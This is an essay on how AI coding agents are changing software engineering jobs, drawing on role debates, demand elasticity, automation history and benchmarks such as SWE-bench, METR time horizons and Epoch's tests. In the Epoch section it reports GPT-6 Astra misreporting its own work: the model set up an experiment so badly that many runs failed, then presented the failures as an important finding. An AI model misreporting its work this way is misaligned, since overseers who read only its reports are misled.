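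Others expect the jobs of engineer and product manager to overlap more, or even merge. In *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?*, Gergely Orosz (2026), who writes the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, argues that the two professions will overlap more because product managers now need fewer engineers to get something built and engineers need less product management. Adam Tornhill goes further in *Coding Is Dead (…But It Still Smells Funny)*. Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in October 2025 after more than 30 years as a programmer, thinks the jobs of product manager, software architect and technical lead are merging into one, the "expert generalist," who decides what to build, how the whole system should work and how to divide the work among agents. He notes that each of those jobs used to pay well, and now one person has to master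 all of them for one salary.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng reaches a similar view. In 2025 he argued in *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck* that agents write code so quickly that deciding what to build now holds projects up. In *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists*, he writes that some teams have responded by going from eight engineers per product manager to as few as one. But then the two have to keep explaining things to each other, which is also slow. The fastest teams Ng sees have engineers who understand users well enough to make product decisions themselves. He also advises product managers to learn to build.

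If product managers can build, some companies may try to do without engineers. Orosz says product staff and designers can already make prototypes themselves. In *How to manage the inevitable mess of running a company*, Gothelf (2026) describes two relatives whose employers, with about 100 and 4,000 people, are merging product management and design into a single job. These "creators" or "builders" are supposed to take an idea all the way to customers, but neither company has worked out how. Two relatives are a tiny sample, but the problem they describe also exists at OpenAI, where anyone can build an app that relies on the company's shared data systems. When such an app fails, the infrastructure team has to deal with it, and "nobody owns it anymore except us," a member of the team told the publication Every. Andrew Ambrosino of OpenAI thinks abolishing the product role is a terrible idea,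 and Gothelf quotes his comparison: "Yes, you can use Excel, but you cannot work on the finance team."

### A day of directing agents

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that banned itself from writing code. Three engineers, later seven, started an empty project in August 2025. Five months later it had about a million lines of code, all written by Codex. The engineers chose what to work on, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria (the conditions a finished feature must meet) and checked the results. When an agent got stuck, they asked which tool or document it lacked and had Codex write it. For a while they also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. But the product was new and its users were mostly OpenAI staff, which makes it an easier case than software that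 customers have relied on for ten years.

Suppose clinics complain to the dental software company that patients forget their appointments, and an engineer there decides to add reminders by text message.

She starts with the specification. She phones two clinics and learns that patients ignore the emails they already get. She decides that each patient should get one text at 10 a.m. clinic time the day before the appointment. The text must not name the treatment, because other people may see the phone. Patients who have opted out get nothing, and a patient who moves an appointment gets a reminder only for the new time.

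Then she splits the work among three agents. One stores patients' choices about texts, one builds a settings page for the clinics and one sends the messages. *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (Osmani, 2026) gives a sample instruction for a job about this size. The agent must do only what the acceptance criteria require and leave login, billing and existing tests alone. It then opens a draft pull request that lists the checks it ran, the remaining risks and any decision a person still has to make, but it may not merge its own work.

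While the agents are busy, she starts other agents on unrelated bugs. Osmani, a software engineer, may have five or ten sessions open at once, and he once lost track and asked for a dark colour scheme in the wrong project.

One agent asks when to send reminders for Monday appointments, because the day before is a Sunday, when nobody at the clinic can answer patients who reply. She decides to send them on Friday.

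The agent that sends the messages has finished, and its tests pass. Reading the changes, she notices that the program resends the message whenever the texting service takes more than five seconds to respond, so a patient might get the same reminder three times. She sends the work back and asks for a unique number on each message so the service can detect and ignore repeats. Sending work back takes time even when agents do the repairs. In a demonstration by Osmani, a feature that passed every check took 7 minutes, while one with two rejections and a human decision took 56.

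She approves the corrected version, releases it to one clinic and watches it for a few days. If patients there get reminders for cancelled appointments, she has to answer for it, although she typed none of the code. Nicholson (2025) reports in *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* that OpenAI's engineers talk about keeping people "fully accountable for every line that ships." That can be hard to do. Osmani once merged a feature because the tests passed and it seemed to work, then found a couple of days later that he couldn't explain how it worked.

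### Product manager, technical lead or architect?

When the engineer moved the Monday reminders to Friday, she was doing a product manager's work. But a product manager would normally have relied on an engineer to catch the repeated texts. In *AI and the Future of the Product Role* (2026), Marty Cagan of SVPG still has product managers take their prototypes to engineers for this kind of judgment. Someone who directs agents alone has no engineer to ask, so she has to judge both what clinics need and whether the program is sound.

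The comparison is also loose because, as Cagan points out, companies give the title of product manager to people with quite different jobs. Some receive a list of features from management and coordinate the people who build them. Others, often called product owners, manage the team's queue of work. A third group receives a problem, such as missed appointments, and has to find a solution. Cagan thinks this third job will matter more as building gets cheaper. He expects companies to need fewer coordinators because engineers and their agents can do much of that work, and says companies are already phasing out product owners. SVPG sells training for the kind of product manager he favours, but his distinction is still useful. An engineer who only hands tickets to agents and tracks their progress is doing the kind of product management that Cagan expects to decline.

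"Technical lead" describes most of the engineer's day better than "product manager" does. A technical lead splits work among a few engineers, sets the standards, reviews what they produce and takes responsibility for it, while someone else usually decides what customers need. Orosz expects the traits of a technical lead to be in greater demand, and Brezak Brkan, in *OpenAI Shares How They're Turning Engineers into AI Team Leads*, calls engineers who set goals and guardrails for agents technical leads. In *Experts Lead Experts* (2026), Cagan says the best product companies put experts in charge of other experts. If that is also wise with agents, an engineer should direct coding agents.

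"Architect" fits another part of the work, designing the system and the rules that everyone building it must follow. Lopopolo's team fixed which parts of the program could depend on which others, and automatic checks rejected any code that broke the rules. He says companies usually put off such strict rules until they have hundreds of engineers, but with agents his team needed them almost from the start. *From Stonemasons to Carpenters* (Hilton, 2026) compares this work to making the wooden forms that give concrete its shape. Hilton's grandfather built concrete bridges but was a carpenter by trade, because his crew spent most of its time making those forms. Tornhill expects some developers to become "enablers" who specialize in this kind of work, improving the tests and tidying old code so that agents can handle it.

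Whether "technical lead" or "product manager" fits better will probably depend on how good AI gets at judging code. As long as agents miss faults like the repeated texts, whoever directs them needs to be a technical lead. If other agents caught nearly all such faults, a person with no engineering training could direct the work, and "product manager" would be about right. Engineers would then have to compete for the job with people who may know the customers better.

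### Whether AI will direct the agents too

People who expect replacement can answer that directing agents is another set of tasks for AI to learn. Agents already do some of this work. On Lopopolo's team, human review of pull requests is optional because agents do almost all of the reviewing. From a single prompt, an agent can reproduce a bug, fix it, respond to reviews and merge the change, consulting a person only when it needs human judgment. Lopopolo warns that this depends on how the team built the project and may not work elsewhere without similar effort.

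At the credit-card company Imprint, the change took about six months. Will Larson writes in *Trying the Software factory pattern* (2026) that in January the aim was to get every engineer to use Claude Code daily. By July, so many tickets were trivial that engineers could no longer practically handle them from their own computers, and the company introduced a system called "Agent Fleet" for them. Some engineers now run teams of agents that have lasting roles and talk to one another, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Steve Yegge on Building Software Factories* (2026). Agents may therefore soon take over splitting up and assigning work, which filled part of the engineer's morning in the dental example.

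In *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026), Laurie Voss, a co-founder of the code-sharing service npm, expects agents to take over code review and maintenance soon, followed by releasing software and keeping it running as more people use it. Deciding what to build and what counts as good may be safe from automation, partly because Voss hasn't seen anyone give these decisions to an agent. But at least one company has tried. Gothelf describes an agent that consults competitors' products, the company's own data and a set of simulated users to judge whether an idea is worth building, then draws the screens within minutes. The agent apparently approves every idea, so it can't replace a product manager, but companies clearly want to automate this work as well.

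Tornhill has three replies to the claim that AI will eventually handle everything. People will use better tools to attempt harder things, most existing systems are too messy for agents to work on alone, and nobody should bet a career on AI taking over soon. The second reply is the strongest for now, although the enablers Tornhill describes would gradually remove that obstacle. More ambitious software will mean more hard work, but AI might do it. The career advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence about what AI will be able to do.

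Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, argues that a company can leave agents unsupervised where a check is easy to run, frequent and hard to fool, such as a nightly job that fixes one small style fault. It should keep a person wherever a mistake would be serious and no automatic check would catch it, as in billing or login. He doubts that better models will soon remove this limit, because it can take months or years to find out whether a design was good, which makes it hard to train models to design well. Amodei would reply that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work. Whether they do is unsettled, and both the future need for supervision and Amodei's forecast for the rest of the job depend on it.

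Companies may also want a person to direct the agents because somebody has to answer to customers when things go wrong. But one person can answer for a lot of software, so this protects the role much better than it protects most engineers' jobs.

### How many directors a company needs

Even if the role survives, one engineer with agents may do the work of a whole team. *The Future of Software Engineering with AI* (Orosz, 2026) reports that about 20 engineering leaders at an event in February 2026 said their teams were shrinking. One, from a 200-year-old agricultural company, said teams of six to ten people were becoming teams of three or four. But Rajeev Rajan, the chief technology officer of the software company Atlassian, said some of his teams were "not necessarily getting smaller," even though they write no code themselves and produce two to five times as much.

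Smaller teams don't have to mean fewer engineers. A company that cuts its teams from eight people to four still employs everyone if it runs twice as many teams. Ng's ratios are ambiguous in the same way. A company with 80 engineers and 10 product managers that wants equal numbers of each could hire 70 product managers, dismiss 70 engineers, or turn 35 engineers into product managers and have 45 of each. People usually mean only the last of these when they say that engineers will become product managers.

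One very small team shows how a company could end up needing either more engineers or fewer. *Is the software factory working?* (Cate, 2026) reports that two engineers directing agents raised the number of pull requests they merged 24-fold in about six months. The share that were for new features fell from 66% to 16%, so pull requests for features rose only about sixfold (24 × 16/66). Much of the remaining growth was in tests and other safeguards, which agents can produce with less human attention. Cate says having only two engineers limits how many features the team can produce. A third engineer might therefore be worth hiring, but a company that was content with its old rate of new features might need fewer than two.

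The jobs that remain may also be hard for beginners to get. As Voss describes it, junior developers used to turn well-specified tickets into mediocre code, and after about ten years of correction from senior colleagues they had enough judgment to be senior themselves. Agents now take those tickets, so companies that want experienced people to direct agents in 2036 will have to train them some other way.

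If one engineer with agents can do what five did before, all five keep their jobs only if customers will pay for about five times as much work. Voss's forecast assumes that people's need for software has no upper limit, and Voss admits that readers who reject this assumption probably think the profession is doomed.

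## The case that demand for programmers will last

Voss's optimism depends on two claims. The first is that part of an engineer's job is hard to automate, so companies will need engineers however well AI writes code. The second is that people buy much more software when it gets cheaper. Higher sales alone won't keep engineers employed, because if agents could do the whole job, companies would meet the extra demand with more agents.

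### Deciding, executing and delivering

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of AI as Normal Technology divide software development into deciding, executing and delivering. Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying and planning. Executing is designing and writing the program. Delivering includes testing it, fitting it into other systems and maintaining it. People move back and forth between these stages, all of which require an understanding of the code and the business. In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI reduces the work of executing but leaves the other two stages largely unchanged. The dental company's text reminders fit this pattern, since agents wrote the code but the engineer set the rules and caught the repeated texts.

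Even perfect coding agents might change little from now on, because coding is only part of a programmer's work. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging were only about a third of the work to begin with. By Amdahl's law, doing that third instantly would make an engineer 1.5 times as fast. But the result depends heavily on the estimate. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a 2019 review in which coding took up from 9% to 61% of developers' time. At 61%, the engineer would be about 2.6 times as fast.

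Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to make more of the decisions too, but they think people will then move on to harder ones. Once every dental software company has an agent that picks sensible times for reminders, picking them well no longer wins customers, and the companies have to compete on something agents can't yet decide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no end to this process because software keeps getting more complex. That is plausible as long as people remain better than AI at some decisions customers care about, but we can't infer from it how many people a company needs to make those decisions.

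Delivery is also hard to automate, because somebody has to be sure the program works. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) quotes the economist Christian Catalini as saying that AI is making things much cheaper to generate but not to verify. Narayanan's research group compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so a company could safely hand over those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, so a person would have to check everything.

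AI may become more reliable, but Narayanan and Kapoor have another argument that would still apply. They say societies can choose to keep people accountable for software through law, policy and professional norms, and liability law already does much of this. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. This argument is as much a proposal as a forecast, since it depends on what people allow AI to do.

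### Brooks on essential and accidental difficulty

Fred Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* (1986) divides the work of building software into two kinds. Essential tasks create the complex structure of ideas that makes up a program. Accidental tasks, meaning incidental ones, express those ideas in a form that a computer can run. For the dental company, deciding what happens when two patients pick the same free slot is an essential task, and writing that rule in a programming language is an accidental one. A better language makes the rule easier to write, but somebody still has to decide what the rule should be.

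Brooks concluded that no single development in technology or management promised even a tenfold improvement in productivity within a decade. By Amdahl's law, eliminating all the accidental work would give a tenfold gain only if that work had taken up at least 90% of engineers' time. AI as Normal Technology notes that people already hoped in 1986 that AI would make programmers far more productive, and that Brooks expected it to reduce only the accidental work.

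But modern agents do more than translate finished ideas into code. The agent that asked when to send reminders for Monday appointments found a gap in the idea itself, although a person filled it. Brooks's distinction identifies the difficulties that better notation can't remove. If AI becomes good at filling gaps in an idea, that work will still be essential, but engineers may no longer do it.

Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, give a reason to think people will keep this work. Much of what an engineer needs to know exists only in somebody's head, and customers often can't explain what they want until they have used the program. Such misunderstandings can be far more dangerous than faulty code. A study by the US National Academies, which Kang and Shaw cite, attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems. In 1993, for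 example, a Lufthansa plane overran a wet runway and two people died. The software that controlled reverse thrust relied partly on wheel speed to tell whether the plane had landed, and nobody had allowed for wheels skimming over the water. Testing the program against its specification would not have revealed the problem, because the specification had the same flaw.

Kang and Shaw think AI will probably never automate this work completely. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that companies can pay people to let them record any kind of work and train AI on the recordings. Some already do, and Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, describe a "quiet gold rush" to capture how professionals work, with Meta studying its own employees. If a clinic doesn't yet know what it wants, recordings won't contain that information, but they may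 show how engineers find out, for instance by building a rough version and watching the receptionist use it. An AI might learn to do the same. Tacit knowledge will probably make this work slow to automate, but it is a weak reason to think that automation will never happen.

### How cheaper software can create jobs

Suppose AI multiplies the software each engineer produces by *g*. Each piece of software then takes 1/*g* as much of an engineer's time, and if prices fall in step, it also costs 1/*g* as much. The elasticity of demand, *ε*, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If *ε* stays constant, purchases grow by a factor of *g*^*ε*. Dividing purchases by output per engineer gives the change in jobs:

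*g*^*ε* / *g* = *g*^(*ε* − 1).

| Output per engineer | Jobs if *ε* = 0.5 | Jobs if *ε* = 1 | Jobs if *ε* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 18% fewer | no change | 22% more |
| 2 times as much | 29% fewer | no change | 41% more |
| 10 times as much | 68% fewer | no change | 216% more |

So the same technology can create jobs if the elasticity of demand is above 1 or destroy them if it is below 1, and larger productivity gains magnify either effect.

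Narayanan and Kapoor believe that demand for software is highly elastic, unlike demand for food. People can eat only so much, so farm machinery eliminated most farm jobs, but the amount of software has grown about a millionfold, and a modern car runs roughly 100 million lines of code. People now use AI to make small, single-purpose programs that nobody would have paid for before. Most software engineers already work outside the software industry, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that share might grow. They suggest that investors might buy ordinary businesses, such as dental practices, and put engineers inside them, though they add that this may turn out to be hype. They see less room for growth in consumer apps, which compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention, than in business software, which can take over work that people still do by hand.

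The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that if programmers become ten times as productive but there are twenty times as many opportunities to use software, the world needs twice as many programmers. In the formula, that result requires an elasticity of about 1.3. With an elasticity of 0.7, the number of programmers would fall by half. O'Reilly assumes the twentyfold increase for the sake of argument, and much of the dispute about jobs is over numbers like this one, which nobody has measured well.

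Prices may also fall less than the formula assumes. Suppose engineers' pay makes up half the price of the dental company's software, and the rest covers sales, support and computers. If the engineers become twice as productive and the company passes on all the savings, the price falls by 25%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, purchases rise by only 54%, so the company needs 23% fewer engineers. Keeping them all would require an elasticity of about 2.4.

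But AI can raise demand for software without lowering its price. The economist James Bessen (2026) points out in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* that automation also improves products and makes new ones possible. A clinic might buy software that predicts which patients will miss appointments, even if its scheduling program is no cheaper than before.

### What Bessen's figures show

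Bessen reports that the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their productivity, which he measures as software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. He calls the recent rise only suggestive because it covers just three years.

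He also says that output has grown by about 9.3% a year, but he doesn't say over which period. Jobs grow when output grows faster than productivity, so we can use the other figures to check whether the 9.3% fits the years since 2022. If it applied to those years, jobs would have grown by about 3.1% a year (1.093/1.06), adding roughly 220,000 developers by February 2026. Bessen reports an increase of more than 400,000, which would have required output to grow by about 12% a year.

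The 9.3% is probably an average for 2003 to 2025, so it doesn't measure how fast output has grown since ChatGPT. Productivity grew by about 4.2% a year over that period, so if the 9.3% covers the same years, jobs grew by about 4.9% a year. That is close to the long-run growth implied by DeLong's figures in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*: the US had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995, and 2.25 million developers plus 250,000 programmers in 2025, an increase of about 5.5% a year.

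Bessen's data show that demand for software has outpaced productivity for two decades, but not that lower prices were the reason. If lower prices explained all the growth in output, the price elasticity of demand would be about 2.2. But people also bought more software because they got richer, bought smartphones and moved their businesses online. They would have done some of this even if prices had stayed the same, so the true elasticity must be lower, and the data don't show whether it is above 1.

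Bessen's conclusion also concerns fairly modest productivity gains. He cites case studies in which AI raised developers' productivity by 30%, 50% or more, and doubts that a 50% gain would cause job losses when a 150% gain between 2003 and 2025 did not. Narayanan and Kapoor's work supports him, since they found other motives behind every supposedly AI-driven layoff they examined. His argument is a good answer to people who expect mass layoffs from today's tools, but a weaker one to Amodei, who expects AI to do nearly all of the work.

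### Earlier automation of programming

O'Reilly recounts that the first programmers connected circuits by hand for each calculation. Their successors flipped switches to enter instructions as ones and zeros. Assembly language replaced the numbers with readable commands, one for each small step the machine took. Compilers then let programmers write in higher-level languages such as Fortran and COBOL by translating their code into those steps. Later, operating systems supplied the code that controls printers and screens, and libraries supplied ready-made parts for common jobs. A programmer can now add card payments to a website by connecting it to a service such as Stripe.

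Each change made some hard-won skills nearly useless, yet the number of programmers kept growing. Narayanan estimates that employment has grown roughly 10,000-fold since the days of machine code, though that figure is so large partly because there were hardly any programmers in 1950. People used the time they saved to attempt programs that nobody could have written before.

Some of these tools were also supposed to let ordinary people do without programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Fortran, COBOL and the database language SQL all raised this hope, and that it failed because the hard part was making good decisions, not learning the syntax. WordPress did let people who couldn't code make their own websites, but successful sites then became more complicated, and O'Reilly says the web ended up needing more programmers.

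The comparison with AI is weakest on who does the work that new tools create. A compiler translates whatever the programmer writes but can't help her decide what to write next, so each new tool left the next level of work to people. A coding agent can start on that level too, so AI may also do much of the new work it creates.

### What happened to textile workers

Textiles show how long automation can create jobs before it starts to destroy them. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. During the 19th century, machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, but cloth became so much cheaper that people bought far more of it, and textile employment grew for over a century. By the middle of the 20th century, people already had most of the cloth they wanted. Machines kept improving, but lower prices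 no longer increased sales much, and jobs disappeared.

The elasticity in the formula fell from above 1 to below 1. When the price of clothes halves, a person with one good set may buy a second, but a person with twenty may not want another. Foreign competition probably doesn't explain most of the wider loss of factory jobs. Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* cites research that attributes most of the decline in manufacturing since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

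A textile worker in 1900 could have cited many decades of rising employment as evidence that machines create jobs, but that stayed true only for a while. Software developers can cite a similar record today. O'Reilly thinks the world is still far from having all the software it wants, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree. They are probably right at today's prices, but AI could meet the remaining demand quickly. If productivity grows 3.9% a year, developers will take about 60 years to become ten times as productive. If AI achieved the same gain in five years and prices followed, software prices would fall as much in those five years as they otherwise would in 60.

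### When the argument would fail

Even with a high elasticity, the argument would fail if AI could decide what to build and check the result without engineers. Output per engineer would then be unlimited, and at an elasticity of 1.5 the formula would imply unlimited jobs, which is absurd. The formula works only while each extra piece of software needs some of an engineer's time. theahura thinks the whole debate depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities, including managing other AIs. Narayanan accepts that his view of AI holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity," for instance if AI starts to improve itself.

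Demand for engineers could also fall while people are still essential. That would happen if each engineer's output grew faster than sales, either because customers had enough software or because savings on engineers did little to lower prices. It could also happen if the people who direct the agents were not engineers. Lawyers, for example, might build legal software themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor bet against this, but they admit that the distinction may be partly a matter of words and that today's engineers may not be the ones who fill the new roles.

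Demand for programmers also depends on how AI is designed. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source code, in which companies trained agents to produce only compiled programs, which people can hardly read. They think such agents would replace engineers instead of making them more capable. If AI companies found that hiding the code made their agents faster or cheaper, engineers could lose much of their role in delivering software even if the problem of reliability remained unsolved.

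Slow adoption alone doesn't show that demand for programmers will last. Narayanan expects companies to need decades to reorganize around AI, noting that factories took 40 years to rebuild production around electric power. A delay that long could protect many engineers for the rest of their careers. But Amodei also expects delays, and demand could still fall sharply after them.

Even if total demand lasts, many individual engineers could do badly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large differences by seniority, location and type of employer. In June they promised a second essay on the subject, but it is not among the main essays they list up to August in *at a glance*. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, finds that the developers who benefit from AI tools tend to be senior and from richer countries. The number of jobs could therefore keep rising while beginners, or programmers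 in countries that depend on outsourced work, find it harder to get one.

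## Can AI do an engineer's whole job?

Amodei and Narayanan agree that AI is good at writing code, but they disagree about how much of the rest of an engineer's job it will take over. Researchers can now partly measure this. Some give AI tasks that a computer can mark, while others give it real work and ask people to judge the results. AI does much better on the computer-marked tasks.

### What coding benchmarks measure

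SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, dates from 2023 and uses real bugs from open-source projects. Somebody had reported each bug, and the project's developers had later fixed it. The AI gets the report and the code as it was just before the fix, and its repair must pass a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests come from the developers' own fix and fail on the old code. Others already passed on the old code and must still pass, to check that the repair hasn't broken something else.

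Suppose someone reports that a calendar program moves appointments from February 29 to March 1. The hidden tests might try February 29 in several leap years and check that ordinary dates still work. If every test passes, the task counts as solved, even if the AI's code is ugly.

The best model in 2023 solved about 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3% of its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 58.6%, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Scores are lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on long, messy command-line jobs. The toolmaker MindStudio reports 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1.

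The best model overall isn't always the best at software engineering. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows a similar pattern on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from eleven specialized fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank it first overall but call it "bad at software engineering."

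A team may still reject code that passes the tests. Maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, rejected half of the AI pull requests that had passed SWE-bench's tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). They objected that the code was poorly written or broke the project's conventions. If maintainers also rejected half of Fable 5's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, its score would fall from 80% to 40%. The real figure may well be higher, since the rejected code came from older models.

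SWE-bench also leaves out most of the work around a fix. People have already noticed the fault, described it, decided it's worth repairing, and written tests that show whether the repair works. When a clinic tells the dental software company that its appointments are an hour off, an engineer has to do all of this herself.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they would take a person, something a benchmark score doesn't show.

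METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. One task, described in a review on the blog emptysqua.re, is speeding up a Python program with a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

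An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve has the form

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is exactly one half, so *H* is the 50% time horizon. With a horizon of 27 hours and *k* = 1, a value chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple, the curve gives:

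| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 33% | 54 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 99% | 16 minutes |

The last row is the least certain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could skew the result.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a 27-hour horizon for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten every year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

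The number of hours is much less certain than the rapid growth. METR's previous set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. When METR introduced that set in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% with no change to the model, mostly because the tasks had changed and partly by chance.

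*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the timings, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour result could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

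Equal jumps in the horizon aren't equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI has hardly more trouble with tasks that take people 30 minutes than with tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked. But this difference in difficulty can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

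METR also gave models some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar." In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish because it can't be marked quickly.

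### Why 27 hours isn't 27 hours of an engineer's work

The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent could take over an engineer's job for 27 hours.

One reason is that the agent fails about half the time on tasks of that length, and somebody at the dental company would have to find out which ones went wrong. The company could reduce the failures by learning which tasks suit the agent. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The company may find fewer safe choices among longer tasks. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least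 some of the time, but only four reliably.

The people METR times are also new to the task, like a freelancer or an engineer in her first week. An engineer who has worked on the dental company's program for five years may need only an afternoon for a change that would take a newcomer most of a week, because she already knows where everything is and why. The agent's horizon would be much shorter if METR measured it against her times.

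METR's tasks are also much cleaner than ordinary work. Each one is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests graded it.

An engineer's week is also rarely one long task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. An engineer's 27 hours may contain thirty small jobs, most of them well within an agent's horizon, but the jobs depend on one another and on what she remembers. On Thursday she may reject an otherwise good change because of something a clinic told her on Monday. To take over this week, an agent needs to be reliable and have the knowledge she has, and a longer horizon doesn't guarantee either.

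### Tests on real work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In nearly half of the failures, the work fell below a professional standard, and in more than a third it was incomplete or badly formed.

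According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This rise is harder to dismiss than a rise on a coding benchmark because people judge whole projects. But the projects come from 23 fields, so the index isn't mainly a test of software engineering. A freelancer is also hired by a client who has already decided what to order, and can usually move on once the client accepts the work. The dental company's engineers have to help decide what to build and then maintain it for years.

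Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. People mark the results by the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% means Epoch could safely automate the task. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

That doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it, and the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, which a manager who read only the report could have believed.

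In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra still got 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

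OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete, without help, the research tasks its own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

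These figures are for research at an AI company, which involves a lot of engineering but isn't typical engineering work. Staff also choose what to delegate. They may have learned to pick tasks that suit agents, which would exaggerate the improvement, or come to trust agents with harder ones, which would hide some of it. Even so, 46% is far from Amodei's third milestone, at which AI does 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish.

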